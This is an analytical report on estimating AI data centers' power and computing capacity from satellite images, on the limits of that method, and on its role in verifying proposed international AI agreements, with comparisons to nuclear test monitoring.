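IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

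At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the team counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 15 MW per fan. A permit for the building states how much water the cooling system can circulate, which provides a check. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat:

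144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, which confirms the estimate of cooling capacity. IT power is somewhat lower, since cooling capacity falls between IT power and total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would therefore be between about 175 and 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (September 2026) puts the IT power of the whole site at 237 MW.

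Estimating the computing capacity takes two more steps:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × performance per chip ÷ performance of an H100

The overheads cover everything besides the chips that draws power, such as memory and networking equipment. For most servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI accounts for these overheads by multiplying the chips' own power by 1.74. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common standard of comparison.

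Epoch AI usually has to guess the type of chip. Unless a company has disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. Newer chips do far more computing with the same power, so an analyst could measure a site's power perfectly and still be far off on its computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Omaha now has the capacity of 199,000 H100s, or about 840 per megawatt. By late 2028 it expects 904,000, or almost 2,300 per megawatt. The site's computing capacity would more than quadruple while its power rose by two-thirds.

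### How large are the errors?

Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 200 MW, the true figure is probably between 143 and 280 MW.

Where the team had another figure to compare, such as one calculated from a known number of chips, the cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. The team had adjusted the model using these same cases, so they are not independent evidence that it is accurate to better than a factor of 1.4. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it.

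The method works better on AI data centers when analysts have more sources to draw on. Epoch AI had six for the power capacity of Stargate Abilene, more than anyone has for the yield of a suspected test at Lop Nur. They included the site's cooling units, its chips and direct reports of that capacity. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and the team settled on 147 MW.

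The worst published error came from misidentifying cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. The team mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat for their size. As a result, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The team had reason to doubt such an extreme result, but a 50 percent error from the same kind of mistake might well have gone unnoticed.

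The method doesn't work on some buildings. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, but it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

The database also misses many sites. It began in November 2025 with 13 American data centers, which had about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 3 December 2026 the estimated share was 46 percent, but the 90 percent interval runs from 30 to 79 percent. The world total comes from estimates of chip sales, so Epoch AI doesn't know exactly how much it is missing. Data centers below 100 MW get less press attention, but together they have a significant amount of computing capacity.

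### Announcements and images in Ajman and Memphis

A Federation of American Scientists study tested how well satellite images can check companies' public claims. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study isn't an outside review of that project, but it compares images with those claims in more detail.

In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free satellite image from the day before supported this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside it. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the building's "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that crews had not finished the foundations, and in late May and June they were still covering them, probably with concrete slabs. The steel frame was not close to finished until about late August. Khazna may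 have meant something else by "steel structures," as the study acknowledges, but in the ordinary sense of the term its announcement was about four months early.

Khazna first said the center would operate by the third quarter of 2025, then changed the date to December 2026 for an "initial project phase." Anyone following the images in spring 2025 could have seen that the center would not be ready by the original date.

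The second case was Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had said that one substation there supplied 8 MW and that another would supply 150 MW. The study identified a third in an image from October 2025 and inferred from its size that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's plans, but the utility had announced the extra 150 MW in May, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct estimate made without that information. Epoch AI's cooling estimate for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which includes the expected 300 MW but would also fit a much smaller or larger site.

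Images had their clearest practical effect on the site's gas turbines. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12. The original photographs were taken on a special airplane flight, although the study argues that a satellite could have provided the same evidence. An ordinary image doesn't show how many turbines are running, but a count was enough here because the permit limited the number installed.

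In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists replied that analysts can still use the images to verify construction and roughly estimate capacity.

Epoch AI's later results resolve only part of the objection. They show that analysts can estimate how much power a large site *could* use, but a data center can run well below its capacity. Epoch AI's chip numbers come mostly from sales records and assumptions about what the owner installed, as one would expect if Heim and Pilz were right about chips.

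### Horinger, with few permits to check against

Checking is harder in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. The biggest tenant files no annual report with US regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never sold shares to the public.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the northern zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor had no visible cooling. Buildings in the other zones had many more units. AI servers tend to produce over ten times as much heat in the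 same space as ordinary servers, so Cottier and Bye left the northern zone out of their estimate. They estimated that four apparently complete buildings elsewhere on the campus had a combined IT power of 286 MW.

They also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had colored "ghosts." Many satellites record each color a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these signs to date the site's growth:

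| Building | Zone | Evidence | Running by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | Complete; fans moving | June 2025 |
| 4 | South | Complete; fans moving; cars parked outside | May 2026 |
| 5 | South | Complete; fans moving | August 2026 |
| 2 | West | Local notice of completion, plus three months to install servers | December 2026 (forecast) |

The moving fans are good evidence that a building is in use, and nothing comparable exists for a test tunnel. They don't show how full the building is, though. The same page lists only 216 MW for the four buildings, not 286. The reason appears to be an adjustment for empty racks, the frames that hold the servers. Reports say that about 76 percent of the racks in the Horinger district are occupied, and:

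286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

So a quarter of the estimated capacity depends on a district-wide average, and analysts can't use satellite imagery to check whether that average holds for these buildings. If Huawei filled its racks before others in the district did, the true figure would be higher.

The chips are even less certain. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. They estimated that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. The 90 percent interval is 36,000 to 141,000, almost a fourfold range.

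Their main conclusion, that Horinger is far behind the largest AI data center, holds despite this uncertainty. Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is right, the interval for Horinger puts that share between 3 and 12 percent.

A sound power estimate can still leave the owner of the chips uncertain, as at another large Chinese site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the site's IT power at 221 MW but identifies the chips' owner only as "possibly" ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

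### Two tasks compared

| | Underground nuclear test | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| How long there is something to see | Days or weeks before the explosion; often little afterward | Years |
| Does the size show outside? | Hardly: a 3-ton and a 3-kiloton device may lie at the same depth | Yes: more power needs more cooling |
| Records to check against | Few; states keep them secret | Permits, utility statements and company reports, mainly in the United States |
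| Where to look | A few known sites | Hundreds of large sites and many thousands of small ones |
| Other ways to detect it | A worldwide seismic network | No network that detects computing |

Data centers stay visible far longer than some activity at nuclear test sites. If clouds and cost leave an analyst with one usable image of a test site each month, that image has about a 10 percent chance of catching a crew that works outside a tunnel for three days. A data center's cooling towers appear in every image for years, so an analyst who misreads one image can check another.

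Heat images, which are of little use at a test tunnel, could add to this advantage. SatVu, a British company with heat-sensing satellites, released a heat image of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas. Payload, a space industry news outlet, reports that SatVu thinks such images can help people learn when a data center first comes online, perhaps before its owner announces it. A satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026 can distinguish details as small as 3.5 meters, far smaller than Landsat's heat sensor can.

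Epoch AI can also measure its errors, because companies and local governments publish figures for some of the same buildings. At test sites, analysts have had only North Korea's six announced tests and a few declared experiments in Nevada to learn from. But Epoch AI's error rates come largely from companies that weren't trying to hide anything, many of which advertise their data centers. The rates could be much higher for a state that was trying to mislead analysts.

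The search is easier for nuclear tests. Analysts know where Punggye-ri, Lop Nur and Novaya Zemlya are, but a secret data center could be in any industrial district. If monitors used a program to check 100,000 large buildings for ten hidden data centers, and it found all ten but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one flagged building in a hundred would be a hidden data center. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

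### Capacity is not use

Once analysts have found a data center, they struggle to tell from images what it is being used for, as they do at a test site. A tunnel can be used for a permitted experiment or a banned one, and in Nevada it was nearly impossible to classify even declared work from images alone. A data center can likewise use the same chips and cooling units to train a powerful new model or to run an existing one for customers.

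Measuring a data center's power more precisely wouldn't settle what its chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how inspectors might confirm that chips are not carrying out a large training run. They think it would probably be difficult to identify the work from outside measurements such as power consumption, at least if a well-equipped state were trying to disguise it. Satellite images, which show only fans and vapor, provide much less information than a power meter inside the building.

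Images also do not show who is using the chips, which AI companies often rent from cloud companies under secret contracts. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, even though the site is in the United States and Google owns the chips.

Seismic stations in other countries may record the waves from an unauthorized nuclear explosion, but a forbidden training run sends no such signal abroad. Governments would have to monitor the chips directly or learn about the run from people involved.

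### How to hide a data center

The easiest way to escape satellites is to build small. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out what a data center would show at different sizes:

| Capacity in H100s | Approximate power | What shows outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
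| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

They conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. The threshold comes from a single experiment, in which a program searching for data centers found every one above 10 MW in its sample and none of the four below. Four misses are too few to fix the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may do better. But smaller sites lack distinctive cooling equipment, which is a physical reason to expect a limit near 10 MW.

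Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which splits one training run among several sites, will allow many data centers to act as one. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have 100,000 in total, but each would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Such a run would be less efficient, but a state that wanted secrecy might accept that.

A state could also disguise a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Their estimates of how well satellites work at each size assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

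*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the most exotic option, putting data centers on the seabed. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company now runs underwater data centers commercially. The paper considers a much larger cluster, with the capacity of 100,000 H100s, which would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 capsules spread over 2 to 9 hectares of seabed.

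Neither optical nor radar satellites could see the capsules at about 35 meters, the depth of today's underwater sites. Their heat would probably not reveal them either. In the worst case considered, a current of only 0.17 meters per second would carry off enough heat to keep the surface within 0.3 degrees Celsius of normal, which is within the sea's natural variation.

Repairs would be a greater problem than detection. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many repairs require someone to reseat or clean a connector by hand. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers in Microsoft's underwater capsule failed, an eighth of the rate on land, but sealing the capsule doesn't prevent faulty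 optical connections.

Construction of the cluster would also be visible. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables a large site would need. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the few shipyards able to make the capsules. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a state to prefer a mine, an excavated cavity or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines and trucks can deliver equipment without attracting attention.

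An underground data center is a closer parallel to a nuclear test tunnel. A state can seal a tunnel and leave after a contained explosion, but a data center has to get rid of its heat for as long as it runs. At 100 MW it would need vents, cooling towers or a large flow of water, and satellites might detect these even if analysts couldn't identify the source of the heat. The state could plausibly attribute these signs to a power station or steelworks if there were one next door.

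### What proposed AI agreements expect of satellites

Several researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals that specify how to check compliance, and six of them include satellite surveillance. Satellites are attractive mainly because one country can use them without another's permission. Drones capture more detail, but a government can keep them out of its airspace.

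Most of these authors don't want to depend on satellites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each intended to be able to catch violations by itself. They include security features built into chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and programs for whistleblowers. The paper lists satellite images separately, among less robust supplements that would be most useful for directing inspectors to suspicious sites. Heim, who had doubted the value of images in 2024, is a co-author.

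The devices attached to chips would serve the same purpose as a radiation detector beside a subcritical experiment. Both measure the activity itself rather than the building around it, and both raise the worry that they could reveal secrets. With AI, a country would want to be sure that the equipment couldn't copy its models. Much of the technology for monitoring AI chips still has to be developed and tested.

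Scher and Thiergart would track the chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Very few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle follow each one from production to a registered site. They could start by visiting declared data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras, which requires access but no new technology.

That plan is weakest for chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, but roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. A million chips is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and is ten times the 100,000 that they consider difficult to conceal at one site.

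The Federation of American Scientists is more favorable to satellites and recommends them as one part of verifying future agreements. It points out that the IAEA already has a team that analyzes satellite images for its nuclear inspections. This precedent is encouraging, but IAEA inspectors can also visit declared nuclear sites in most countries.

The usefulness of satellites depends on what an agreement prohibits. They could probably help enforce a ban on new data centers above 100 MW, but they would be nearly useless for enforcing the strictest limit in the eight proposals, which would require monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster that size is about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find.

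The gap may also widen over time, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with less computing. An agreement would have to lower its limits to remain effective. If a dangerous system needs 50,000 H100s today and 5,000 in a few years, satellites would probably find the site needed to build it now but would probably miss the smaller site needed later.
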